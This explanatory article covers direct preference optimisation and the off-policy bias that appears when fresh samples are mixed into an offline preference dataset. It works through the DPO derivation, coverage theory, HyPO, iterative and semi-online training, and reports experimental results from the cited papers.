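# Adding fresh samples to an offline preference dataset for direct preference optimisation, and the off-policy bias that results

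## Preference pairs, DPO and the three sets of log-probabilities

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model to give responses closer to what people, or a stand-in for them, prefer. Each training example contains a prompt and two responses, one chosen and one rejected, and training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented the method as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a reward model to score responses and then trains the language model to earn high scores. DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Developers adopted it quickly. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B among the models that used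 DPO or a variant.

Because DPO does not sample from the model during training, its preference pairs become less representative of what the model writes as training changes it. The pairs normally exist before training starts, and other models often wrote them. *SAIL* (2026) describes the same problem in image diffusion models, where the updated model increasingly diverges from a preference dataset that predates it. Many practitioners respond by adding pairs sampled from the model itself. The resulting dataset mixes responses of different ages and origins, and the DPO loss treats them all the same way.

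The policy is the language model in training, with its current weights. DPO measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, which is usually the policy's starting checkpoint. The sampler is the model, checkpoint and sampling settings that produced a stored response. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. A 60-token response with a log-probability of −42 averages −0.7 per token, which corresponds to a probability of about one half.

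### How preference pairs come about

In the pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues describe, developers first fine-tune a model on good example responses (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). They then sample two responses to each prompt from this model and ask human labellers which one they prefer. A classifier can replace the human labellers. For an experiment on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four completions for each of 25,000 opening fragments, scored them with a sentiment classifier, and formed all six possible pairs from each set of four.

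Later papers vary both the source of the responses and the method for deciding which is better. *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (2024) describes pairs whose responses come from a single reference model or from several different models, ranked by a language model or a reward model. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) took prompts and candidate responses from UltraFeedback, a public collection, and relabelled them with the ranking model PairRM so that all the datasets being compared reflected the same preferences. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta scored responses to open-ended requests with a reward model and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025). For mathematics, they used an answer checker, paired a random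 correct response with a random incorrect one, and skipped prompts where the model's responses were all correct or all incorrect.

The stored record contains very little of this history. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation of an open-source implementation, describes a format with a prompt, a chosen text and a rejected text. Its example is the prompt "The sky is", with "blue" chosen and "green" rejected. The format has no field for the model that wrote the responses, the checkpoint, the sampling temperature or the probability the sampler assigned to the text.

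Rafailov and colleagues knew that it matters which model generated the preference pairs. Their outline of DPO samples the pairs from the reference model, but they expected practitioners to reuse public datasets. When the model that generated such a dataset is unavailable, they create a reference model by fine-tuning on the chosen responses, which reduces the mismatch between the reference model and the data's true source.

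### From a reward objective to a loss on pairs

The derivation starts from the goal of RLHF. Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The policy $\pi$ should earn a high reward without moving too far from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

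The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses sampled from the policy, and it grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty; Rafailov and colleagues use 0.1 by default. The penalty is needed because a learned reward is accurate only for responses similar to those it was trained on. Without the penalty, the policy can also collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

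Writing out the KL term and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the problem into minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\right]$$

Now define a new distribution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The normalising constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The quantity to minimise is then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})-\log Z(x)$. The policy does not affect $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the optimum is $\pi^{*}$. This is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. With $\beta=0.1$, a reward advantage of 0.5 multiplies the odds of one response against another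 by $e^{5}$, or about 148.

Nobody can compute $\pi^{*}$ directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, then links rewards to labels. Under it, a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the logistic function. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. The remaining step is to put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, in the place of $\pi^{*}$ and look for the weights that make the recorded labels most probable. With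 $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma(m_\theta)\right]$$

where the margin $m_\theta$ compares how far the policy has moved from the reference model on each of the two responses:

$$m_\theta=\beta\left[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\right]-\beta\left[\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)\right]$$

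The opening objective averages over responses sampled from the policy, but the loss averages over the responses in the dataset. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that RLHF, DPO and related methods share the same optimal policy in theory, but that reaching it would take full data coverage and infinite computation. Neither condition holds in practice, and a real dataset leaves the probabilities of responses that nobody sampled largely undetermined.

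### What the gradient does

Write $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ for the implicit reward, the score that the policy's own probabilities assign to a response. The gradient of the loss is then

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\sigma\left(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\right)\left(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right)\right]$$

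(Anyone checking this against the appendix of the DPO paper should know that the appendix swaps the chosen and rejected responses in the loss it differentiates. The version above is that of the main text, and Lambert's step-by-step derivation agrees with it.)

A step against this gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ is a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the Bradley-Terry probability that the rejected response would win if the implicit rewards were the true ones. It is 0.5 when the policy equals the reference model, falls towards 0 once the policy orders the pair correctly by a wide margin, and approaches 1 when the order is badly wrong. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the policy still gets wrong. The weight seems necessary, because when Rafailov and colleagues raised the probability of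 chosen responses and lowered that of rejected ones without it, the model's summaries degenerated into a single repeated word.

The DPO paper calls this factor a "per-example importance weight", which is easy to confuse with the importance ratio in reinforcement learning. That ratio is the probability of a response under the policy divided by its probability under the sampler. The DPO weight involves no sampler and depends on how well the policy orders the two responses, not on how likely the policy now is to write either of them.

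### One pair worked through

Take $\beta=0.1$ and a single pair. The chosen response has 60 tokens, with a log-probability of −42 under the policy and −45 under the reference model. The rejected response has 50 tokens, with a log-probability of −50 under the policy and −48 under the reference model.

The chosen response's log-probability has changed by −42 − (−45) = 3 since training began, so its implicit reward is 0.3. The rejected response's log-probability has changed by −50 − (−48) = −2, so its implicit reward is −0.2. The margin between the two rewards is 0.5, which gives a loss of $-\log\sigma(0.5)=0.474$ and a gradient weight of $\sigma(-0.5)=0.378$. At the start of training, the same pair had a margin of 0, a loss of 0.693 and a weight of 0.5.

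These numbers correspond to a large change in the model. The chosen response is $e^{3}$, or about 20, times as probable as the rejected one under the reference model, and $e^{8}$, or about 3,000, times as probable under the policy. The odds have grown 148-fold, but the implicit rewards give the chosen response only a 62% chance of being preferred, because $\beta$ shrinks the shift in log-odds tenfold before it reaches the logistic function. With $\beta$ this small, the policy can move far from the reference model before a pair stops contributing to the gradient.

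The loss also depends only on the difference between the two responses. If both policy log-probabilities fall by 5, to −47 and −55, the margin is still 0.5, although both responses are now less probable than at the start. According to Hugging Face, DPO typically widens the margin more by lowering the probability of the rejected response than by raising that of the chosen one.

### Offline is one thing, off-policy another

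Ordinary DPO is both offline and off-policy, and discussions often confuse the two terms. Offline data is complete before training begins, whereas online data is collected during training, with a judge labelling new responses as they arrive. A response is on-policy if the current policy sampled it and off-policy if it came from anywhere else, including an earlier checkpoint of the same model.

*Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, finds no agreed definition of online and offline for language models. It counts RLHF as online because a reward model scores responses during training, but reports that some researchers call the same procedure offline when the reward model is fixed. Tajwar and colleagues similarly class RLHF as a form of offline reinforcement learning because the reward model was trained on offline data, even though the responses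 are new. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, make being on-policy part of the definition of online learning by requiring responses from the current policy. They allow that online training would be off-policy if it used online and offline data together, but remark that hardly anyone did so at the time.

Data can be online but off-policy if the sampler lags behind the policy. Lanchantin and colleagues tested semi-online training, which copies the policy's weights to the sampler only once every so many updates. With an interval of 100, the data is online because new responses and labels keep arriving throughout training, but by the end of each interval the weights that generated the responses are almost 100 updates out of date. *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning* uses a similar lag to save time, generating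 new samples while the learner trains on earlier ones. Offline data is almost never on-policy. Even if the starting checkpoint generated the whole dataset, the data is off-policy from the second update.

Guo and colleagues make this last point explicitly and therefore divide the mismatch into two shifts. The initial shift exists when another model generated the data. The gradual shift develops as training moves the policy away from its starting point, however well the data matched at the outset. Fine-tuning on the dataset before DPO, as Rafailov and colleagues suggest, reduces the initial shift but not the gradual one.

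To check that the initial shift is real, Guo and colleagues took a preference dataset of GPT-2 Large responses, added responses from PaLM 2 S, and computed the log-probability of each response under GPT-2 Large. The log-probabilities of the PaLM responses were clearly lower than those of both the chosen and the rejected GPT-2 responses. Summed log-probability also falls with length, so if the PaLM responses were longer, that would explain part of the gap. The experiment covers only the initial shift, because GPT-2 Large was not being trained.

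Suppose the starting checkpoint generated both responses in the worked pair, at temperature 1 and without truncating the distribution. At collection, the policy, the reference model and the sampler are the same model, which assigns a log-probability of −45 to the chosen response and −48 to the rejected one, so the pair is fresh. After a thousand updates, the policy assigns −42 and −50. The stored pair hasn't changed, and its label may be as good as ever. But the policy would now generate the chosen response about 20 times as often as the sampler did, and the rejected one about a seventh as often, while the dataset still holds one copy of each. Across a whole dataset, such discrepancies make an average over the stored pairs differ from an average over what the policy now generates, and this difference is the off-policy bias.

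### Three log-probabilities for one response

A stored response therefore has three log-probabilities that matter, and they go out of date in different ways.

| Log-probability under | When someone computes it | What changes it | In the DPO loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the policy | at every update, with gradients | every update | yes |
| the reference model | once, or at every update, without gradients | replacing the reference model | yes |
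| the sampler | when the sampler writes the response | nothing | no |

The policy's log-probabilities have to be recomputed each time because the gradient flows through them. The reference model's log-probabilities stay constant while that model is frozen, so they are worth storing. Lambert says this halves peak memory, since the trainer no longer has to run two models at once. Hugging Face's trainer uses the model as it was before training as the reference by default, and it can compute all the reference log-probabilities in advance. These stored values are no longer valid if a later round of training uses a newer reference model.

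The sampler's log-probability for a response is fixed when the response is generated, and it depends on the sampling settings as well as the weights. Lanchantin and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 with no truncation, so their sampler's probabilities were the model's own. Guo and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.9, which concentrates probability on the more likely tokens, so even a response from the current weights has a somewhat different log-probability under the sampler than under the policy. Computing the sampler's log-probability later requires the checkpoint and the settings, unless it was saved at the time.

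DPO does not use the sampler's log-probabilities. The original loss code takes only $\beta$ and four numbers per pair, which are the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under the policy and the reference model. Some other methods cannot compute their loss without the sampler's values. For example, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, divides the policy's probability for each token by the probability under the older weights that sampled it, and clips the ratio when it is too far from 1.

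Lanchantin and colleagues count it as an advantage of DPO that it "does not rely on how the samples are generated". This is true of the formula for a single pair, but the average over pairs depends on the sampler, because the sampler determines which pairs are averaged. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) show this in the notation of *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They use IPO, a close relative of DPO with a squared loss, and write the sampling distribution as $\mu$, which appears only beneath the expectation sign. Their online and offline runs use the same loss function, but $\mu$ is the current policy in the online runs and the fixed dataset in the offline runs.

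Fully online training uses the same formula. The policy's weights then affect the result through both the loss and the responses the policy samples, but Guo and colleagues differentiate only the loss and treat each sampled pair as given. The worked pair therefore has a loss of 0.474 and a gradient weight of 0.378 whether the current policy has just written it or another model wrote it a year ago. Hugging Face's trainer logs implicit rewards, margins and the policy's log-probabilities during training, all calculated from the policy and the reference model, and it raises no error if a pair is old or comes from another model.

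## What a fixed dataset cannot determine

Under ideal conditions, DPO arrives at the same policy whichever model wrote the preference pairs. These conditions are that the judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, labelled pairs are unlimited, and some setting of the policy's weights reproduces the optimal policy $\pi^*$ exactly. In addition, that model produces every response that matters, and comparisons link all of these responses, directly or through others.

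Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove a result that explains why. With unlimited labels, minimising the DPO loss is the same as minimising

$$\sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\;\mathrm{KL}\left(p^*(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y\succ y'\mid x)\right)$$

Here $p^*$ is the probability that the judge prefers $y$ to $y'$, $p_\theta$ is the probability that the policy's implicit rewards assign to the same outcome, and $n$ counts how often the dataset compares the two. The sampler affects only the counts. The optimal policy makes every KL term zero, so the counts don't matter unless some are zero. A pair with a zero count drops out of the sum and doesn't constrain the policy.

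How often each pair of responses is compared in the dataset matters when no setting of the policy's weights reproduces $\pi^*$. Gopalan and colleagues construct a case with a best, a middling and a worst response, a reference model that gives each a probability of one third, and a policy with a single adjustable weight. Raising the weight makes the middling response more likely and the best one less likely, and lowering it does the reverse. If most pairs compare the middling response with the worst, DPO raises the weight, because the middling response usually wins, and the average reward falls below that of the reference model. If most pairs compare the best response with the middling one, DPO lowers the weight and the policy improves. The same problem can arise in a language model, because it has far fewer weights than possible responses. The proof assumes a large $\beta$, so it does not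 show how serious the effect is at the usual value of 0.1.

### Three responses, two of them compared

Now keep the other conditions but let the sampler miss a response. A prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The dataset holds unlimited comparisons of A with B and none involving C. Take $\beta=1$ to keep the arithmetic simple, and let the judge prefer A to B three times out of four. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy makes A three times as probable as B. Policies P and Q both do so:

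| | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Policy P | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.562 | 0.10 |
| Policy Q | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.562 | 0.86 |

P and Q would behave very differently in use. Q gives response C four times out of five, although no judge has ever assessed it. P's implicit rewards imply that A beats C 60% of the time, while Q's imply that C beats A 91% of the time. If either prediction is correct, the corresponding policy is exactly $\pi^*$, but more comparisons of A with B would never show which prediction is correct.

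A single pair sampled from Q can provide evidence for P or Q. Two independent samples from Q consist of C and a different response 32% of the time. Another 64% of the time they are both C, which gives the judge nothing to compare. Suppose the samples are A and C, and the judge picks A. The loss on this pair is 0.51 under P and 2.46 under Q, and its gradient moves Q away from C with a weight of 0.91. If the judge picks C instead, the losses are 0.92 under P and 0.09 under Q, and the evidence favours Q. One label is noisy, but repeated labels would show whether P or Q fits the judge's preferences better.

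The reference model would produce such a mixed pair equally often here, because it writes C one time in five. The benefit of sampling from the policy is clearer if the reference model writes C only once in 10,000 attempts. A policy that has drifted towards C will then often produce it for the judge to assess, while the reference model almost never will.

In this example the policy can set the three probabilities independently, but in a neural network, changing the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of similar ones. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, show that this can help. Describe each response by two features, with A at (1, 0), B at (½, ½) and C at (0, 1), and suppose the reward gives more weight to the second feature. B then beats A, and from these comparisons alone DPO learns to give that feature more weight. It raises the probability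 of C, the best response, although C is absent from the data, and lowers the probabilities of A and B. (The printed proof gives the larger weight to the first feature, which would make C the worst response, so the weights need to be swapped.) In a simulation with 500 responses and no shared features, the dataset covered half the responses. DPO raised the average probability of the missing responses even though it had no information about their rewards.

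### Global and partial coverage

Song and colleagues measure coverage by a ratio of probabilities. A sampling distribution $\mu$ covers a policy $\pi$ if $\pi(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$ never exceeds some constant. Their main theorems assume that the reference model sampled the pairs, so $\mu=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Global coverage requires one constant for every possible policy:

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\mathrm{glo}}\quad\text{for all }\pi$$

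Partial coverage requires a constant $C_\kappa$ only for policies whose average KL divergence from the reference model is at most $\kappa$.

In the three-response example, the reference model has global coverage with a constant of 5, since its smallest probability is 0.2. The dataset lacks global coverage because it never contains C. For language models, the constant is enormous even when it is finite. The 60-token response in the earlier worked pair had a log-probability of −45 under the reference model. A possible policy assigns that response probability 1, so $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is at least $e^{45}$, or about $3\times10^{19}$.

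The separation between offline and online methods concerns the KL-regularised reward that RLHF maximises. Song and colleagues assume Bradley-Terry labels, bounded true rewards, and a learned reward whose mean squared error on samples from the reference policy is at most $\varepsilon$. For DPO, the learned reward is the implicit one, including its normalising constant. With global coverage, DPO's policy falls short of the optimum by at most the order of $C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Without global coverage, some policy meets the accuracy condition but has an objective value of minus infinity. If an online method's reward model only outputs values within $\pm R'$, the method needs only partial coverage, and its shortfall is at most the order of $C_\kappa\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, with $\kappa=2R'/\beta$.

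The negative result uses a reference model that gives responses A and B positive probability and C zero probability. Suppose a policy's implicit rewards are too low by $\sqrt\varepsilon$ for both A and B, which the accuracy condition allows. Its probabilities for A and B are then $e^{-\sqrt\varepsilon/\beta}$ times the optimal ones, and the remaining probability goes to C. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reward error of 0.01, C gets 9.5%. The KL divergence is then infinite, because the reference model gives C zero probability. DPO's loss does not reflect this, since it compares the policy with the reference model only on stored responses.

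The proofs of the positive results first bound the shortfall by the average error in the reward difference between a response from the optimal policy and one from the learned policy. The accuracy condition controls that error only for samples from the reference model, and averaging over responses from the two policies instead multiplies it by at most the largest probability ratio. DPO's policy is not guaranteed to stay close to the reference model, so its bound needs the global constant. The online policy is the reference model reweighted by a bounded reward, which keeps its KL divergence from the reference model below $2R'/\beta$, so the constant for that region is sufficient.

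The significant advantage that the theorem gives online methods comes from the bounded reward model. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model that could give C an unlimited score would fail in the same way as DPO, but argue that practitioners routinely clip or normalise rewards. Gopalan and colleagues question whether DPO training would ever output the bad policy that the proof constructs. They also claim that global coverage is not sufficient for DPO. This is compatible with Song and colleagues' result, despite appearing to contradict it, because the single-weight policy cannot represent the true reward accurately and so fails the accuracy condition.

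### HyPO: unlabelled samples as a restraint

Song and colleagues use this analysis to design Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which adds a penalty on the policy's own samples to the ordinary DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{HyPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

At each update, the trainer computes the DPO loss on a batch of stored pairs. It then samples new responses from the current policy and computes the log-ratio of each response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. Multiplying this log-ratio, treated as a constant, by the gradient of the response's log-probability under the policy gives an estimate of the penalty's gradient. Song and colleagues draw two responses per prompt and use each as a baseline for the other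 to reduce noise. HyPO doesn't need labels for the new responses, so it needs no judge during training.

In the three-response example, a very small $\lambda$ would select the policy with the lowest KL divergence among those that minimise the DPO loss. That policy is close to P and gives C a probability of 0.22. The same policy would be selected even if the judge preferred C to A 91% of the time and Q were the right answer. Unlabelled samples can stop the policy from drifting towards an unassessed response, but finding out whether that response is good requires a label.

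The experiments compare HyPO with DPO on summarising Reddit posts and on general chat:

| Task and model | Measure | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, Pythia 1.4B | Win rate, judged by GPT-4 | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| | KL from the reference | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Summarisation, Pythia 2.8B | Win rate, judged by GPT-4 | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| | KL from the reference | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| Chat, Llama 3 8B Instruct | Length-controlled win rate | 28.4% | 30.7% |
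| | MT-Bench score out of 10 | 7.75 | 8.09 |

The fall in KL divergence is large and consistent, but the evidence for better responses is weaker. The summarisation results average three runs, and the smaller model's gain was 4.3 points, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 points for each method. In the chat experiment, HyPO also penalised response length, which DPO did not, so the KL penalty may not account for the whole gain. The chat model scored 8.10 on MT-Bench before either method was applied, and HyPO preserved this score while DPO lowered it.

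HyPO was also slower to train, taking 18 hours per epoch of chat training on eight GPUs, compared with three hours for DPO. Song and colleagues report that HyPO still performs worse than online RLHF on summarisation, and suggest that a separately learned reward function may generalise better than DPO's implicit one.

### How each round improves the next

HyPO leaves the preference dataset unchanged. If a judge is available to label new responses, the policy can instead generate replacement pairs, whose coverage should improve as the policy does. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses this process for DPO in rounds. Each round samples $n$ pairs from the current policy, has the judge label them, and minimises the DPO loss on those pairs alone. The reference model remains the starting checkpoint.

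Their policies assign each response a fixed list of $d$ features and learn one weight per feature. Coverage here compares how much the features vary under the sampler with how much they vary under the optimal policy. A sampler covers the optimal policy badly if its responses hardly differ in some respect in which the optimal policy's responses differ a lot, because comparisons then reveal little about that feature's weight. Let $r_k$ be the distance between the policy's weights and the optimal weights before round $k$, and $C(r)$ the worst coverage constant at distance $r$. With high probability,

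$$r_{k+1}^2\le\frac{c\,C(r_k)}{n}$$

where $c$ collects the remaining constants and logarithms. A policy closer to the optimum has a smaller coverage constant, so its samples give a more accurate estimate, which brings the next policy closer still.

The crudest bound that Kim and colleagues give is $C(r)=e^{2r}$. With $n/c=100$ and a starting distance of 3, updating the sampler after each round reduces the bound on the distance to 2.0, 0.75, 0.21, 0.12 and 0.11 over five rounds. Sampling noise then prevents much further progress. If all five batches come from the starting model, the same formula gives 0.90, and reaching 0.11 would take about 315 batches.

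In general, once the batch size in on-policy DPO exceeds a threshold proportional to the initial coverage constant $C$, the distance to the optimum shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds until it reaches the noise level. To get within $\epsilon$ of the optimum, on-policy DPO needs about $\ln(R/\epsilon)$ rounds, where $R$ is the largest distance that the analysis allows, with batches on the order of $C$ or $R^2/\epsilon^2$, whichever is larger. A method that samples only from the starting model needs on the order of $C/\epsilon^2$ pairs in the worst case to get equally close. This lower bound applies to every offline method, not only to DPO. If another language model wrote the dataset, that model's coverage replaces $C$ in the bound.

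Even with on-policy sampling, the first batch comes from the starting model, so if that model hardly ever writes a useful response, the batch must be large enough to contain some. Under a slightly stronger assumption about how coverage improves, Kim and colleagues recommend a large first batch for this reason, smaller ones as coverage improves, and a large final batch for precision.

### A sampler that needs two rounds

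Kim and colleagues remove the dependence on the starting model's coverage by choosing part of the data deliberately. They use G-optimal design, a method from experimental statistics that selects measurements to minimise the largest uncertainty in any prediction. For each prompt, they find the distribution over responses that minimises the largest uncertainty about differences between responses, and then they choose how often to use each prompt. The resulting distribution depends only on the features, so a developer can compute it and sample from it before training starts.

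Training then takes two rounds. Half of each batch comes from the designed distribution and half from the current policy, which in the first round is the starting model. The designed half of the first batch limits the fitted policy's error on every response, so this policy covers the optimal one well. In the second round, samples from the fitted policy make the estimate accurate on the responses the optimal policy is likely to produce. A batch size on the order of $dR^2/\epsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors, is enough for an error of $\epsilon$, however poor the starting model's coverage is.

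If A, B and C each have a feature of their own, the design gives them equal weight, and the missing comparisons with C appear in the first round. The method is harder to apply to a language model, because the computation ranges over all possible responses to every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{300}$ possible responses of 60 tokens, and most would be gibberish that no judge could usefully compare. Kim and colleagues do not test this sampler, and they leave open whether some structure in the features could remove the need to do the calculation for every prompt.

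### What the experiments support

The experiments do test ordinary on-policy DPO. For summarisation, Kim and colleagues trained a small Pythia model for five rounds, with a larger reward model as the judge. The off-policy baseline trained for five epochs on the pairs from the first round. Over five runs, the on-policy model improved steadily, while the baseline stopped improving early and got worse after its first epoch. This comparison controls well for the origin of the initial data, but the on-policy model was trained on five times as many distinct labelled pairs. A closer test of the theory would train the baseline on the same number of pairs, all sampled from the starting model.

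The starting Llama 3 8B Instruct model had a length-controlled win rate of 32.0% on chat. On-policy DPO raised it to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% over three successive rounds, compared with 41.3% after three off-policy epochs. Off-policy training did better than a single on-policy round, and it also finished slightly ahead on TruthfulQA and the ARC science questions.

These gains are consistent with the theory, but several of its assumptions fail for language models. The analysis treats a network's features as fixed, but fine-tuning changes them. The optimal policy must belong to the policy class, or an extra error remains. The judge must follow the Bradley-Terry model and share the preferences that developers care about, and Kim and colleagues note that training otherwise converges to the judge's preferences. Their proof also requires the optimal policy's responses to vary in every feature direction.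 The constants are so large that, with 4,096 features and $\beta R=1$, the stated condition requires batches of more than 40 billion pairs even with perfect coverage. The result is more useful for explaining why fresh samples help than for deciding how many to collect.

Coverage also fails to explain some practical results. Tang and colleagues sampled a new offline dataset from policies at the end of successful online training and labelled it with their most accurate preference model. Offline training on these pairs improved only slightly on the starting model and performed far worse than the policies that generated the data. In another experiment, they shuffled all the pairs from an online run and trained offline on them. This dataset had exactly the same coverage as the online run, but on three of four tasks training on it did little better than training on the original offline data. On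 the fourth, a chat dataset, it came close to online training. Neither theory can explain the effect of shuffling, because the policy that minimises the loss on a pooled dataset is the same in any order. A real training run takes a limited number of gradient steps and may never reach that minimum, so the result can depend on whether the policy trains on a pair while it still generates similar responses or long afterwards.

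## How old the samples may be: semi-online DPO and replay

The shuffling experiment by Tang and colleagues suggests that a pair is most useful while the policy still generates responses like those in it. Anyone who adds fresh pairs therefore has to decide how often to collect them. Iterative DPO, which trains in rounds as in Kim and colleagues' experiments, may collect them only a few times, while Guo and colleagues' online AI feedback method collects new pairs for every update.

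In online AI feedback, the policy generates two responses to a prompt, a language model judge picks the better one, and a DPO step updates the policy before it generates the next pair. The experiments used PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, as the policy and the much larger PaLM 2-L as the judge. Averaging the judge's scores over both orders of each pair cancelled any preference for the response shown first.

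On Reddit summaries, offline DPO led early, but its win rate against the SFT model dropped sharply at around 3,500 updates. Online DPO kept improving and overtook it after about 4,000. Guo and colleagues showed human raters outputs from the best checkpoint of each method, so the raters never saw offline DPO after its decline. The raters still preferred the online model's summary in 64% of comparisons and the offline model's in 8%, and called the rest ties. On prompts testing helpfulness the figures were 59% and 20%, and on prompts testing harmlessness they were 60% and 4%.

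Part of these margins may come from the change of judge rather than the age of the samples. The offline runs used human labels on responses collected beforehand, while the online runs used a language model's labels on the policy's own responses.

Guo and colleagues classify iterative DPO as on-policy, like their own method. Under the stricter definition used here, only the first update in each round is on-policy. Apart from the judge, the two methods differ mainly in how many updates they make between rounds of sampling.

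### Varying the synchronisation interval

Lanchantin and colleagues made that number an experimental setting, the synchronisation interval $s$ of their semi-online training. At each step the sampler answers a batch of prompts, a judge scores the answers, and the trainer forms pairs and updates the policy. The sampler receives the new weights every $s$ updates, so training is fully online at $s=1$ and offline at $s=\infty$, where the sampler keeps its starting weights. For intervals in between, responses are on average about $s/2$ updates old, or about 50 updates at $s=100$.

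All runs started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues used problems from the NuminaMath collection, leaving out proofs, multiple-choice questions and synthetic problems. The answer checker recognised equivalent forms such as 2/4 and 0.5. The mathematics runs used batches of 64 prompts and $\beta=0.1$. For open-ended requests, they trained for 1,500 updates on 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, with batches of 32 and $\beta=0.01$. The reward model Athene-RM-8B scored the responses to these prompts.

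The table gives accuracy averaged over 50 sampled answers per mathematics problem, and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, judged by a version of GPT-4. Reported standard errors are in brackets.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath test set | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 (1.6) | 33.9 (0.6) | 27.3 (1.3) |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 (1.6) | 36.4 (0.6) | 53.2 (1.5) |
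| Semi-online DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9 (1.2) | 39.3 (0.4) | not reported |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 (1.1) | 39.4 (0.5) | 81.6 (1.0) |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=5$ | not run | not run | 78.7 (1.2) |
| Online DPO, $s=1$ | 58.7 (1.2) | 39.6 (0.5) | 83.1 (1.0) |
| GRPO | 58.1 (1.3) | 38.8 (0.5) | 75.2 (1.2) |

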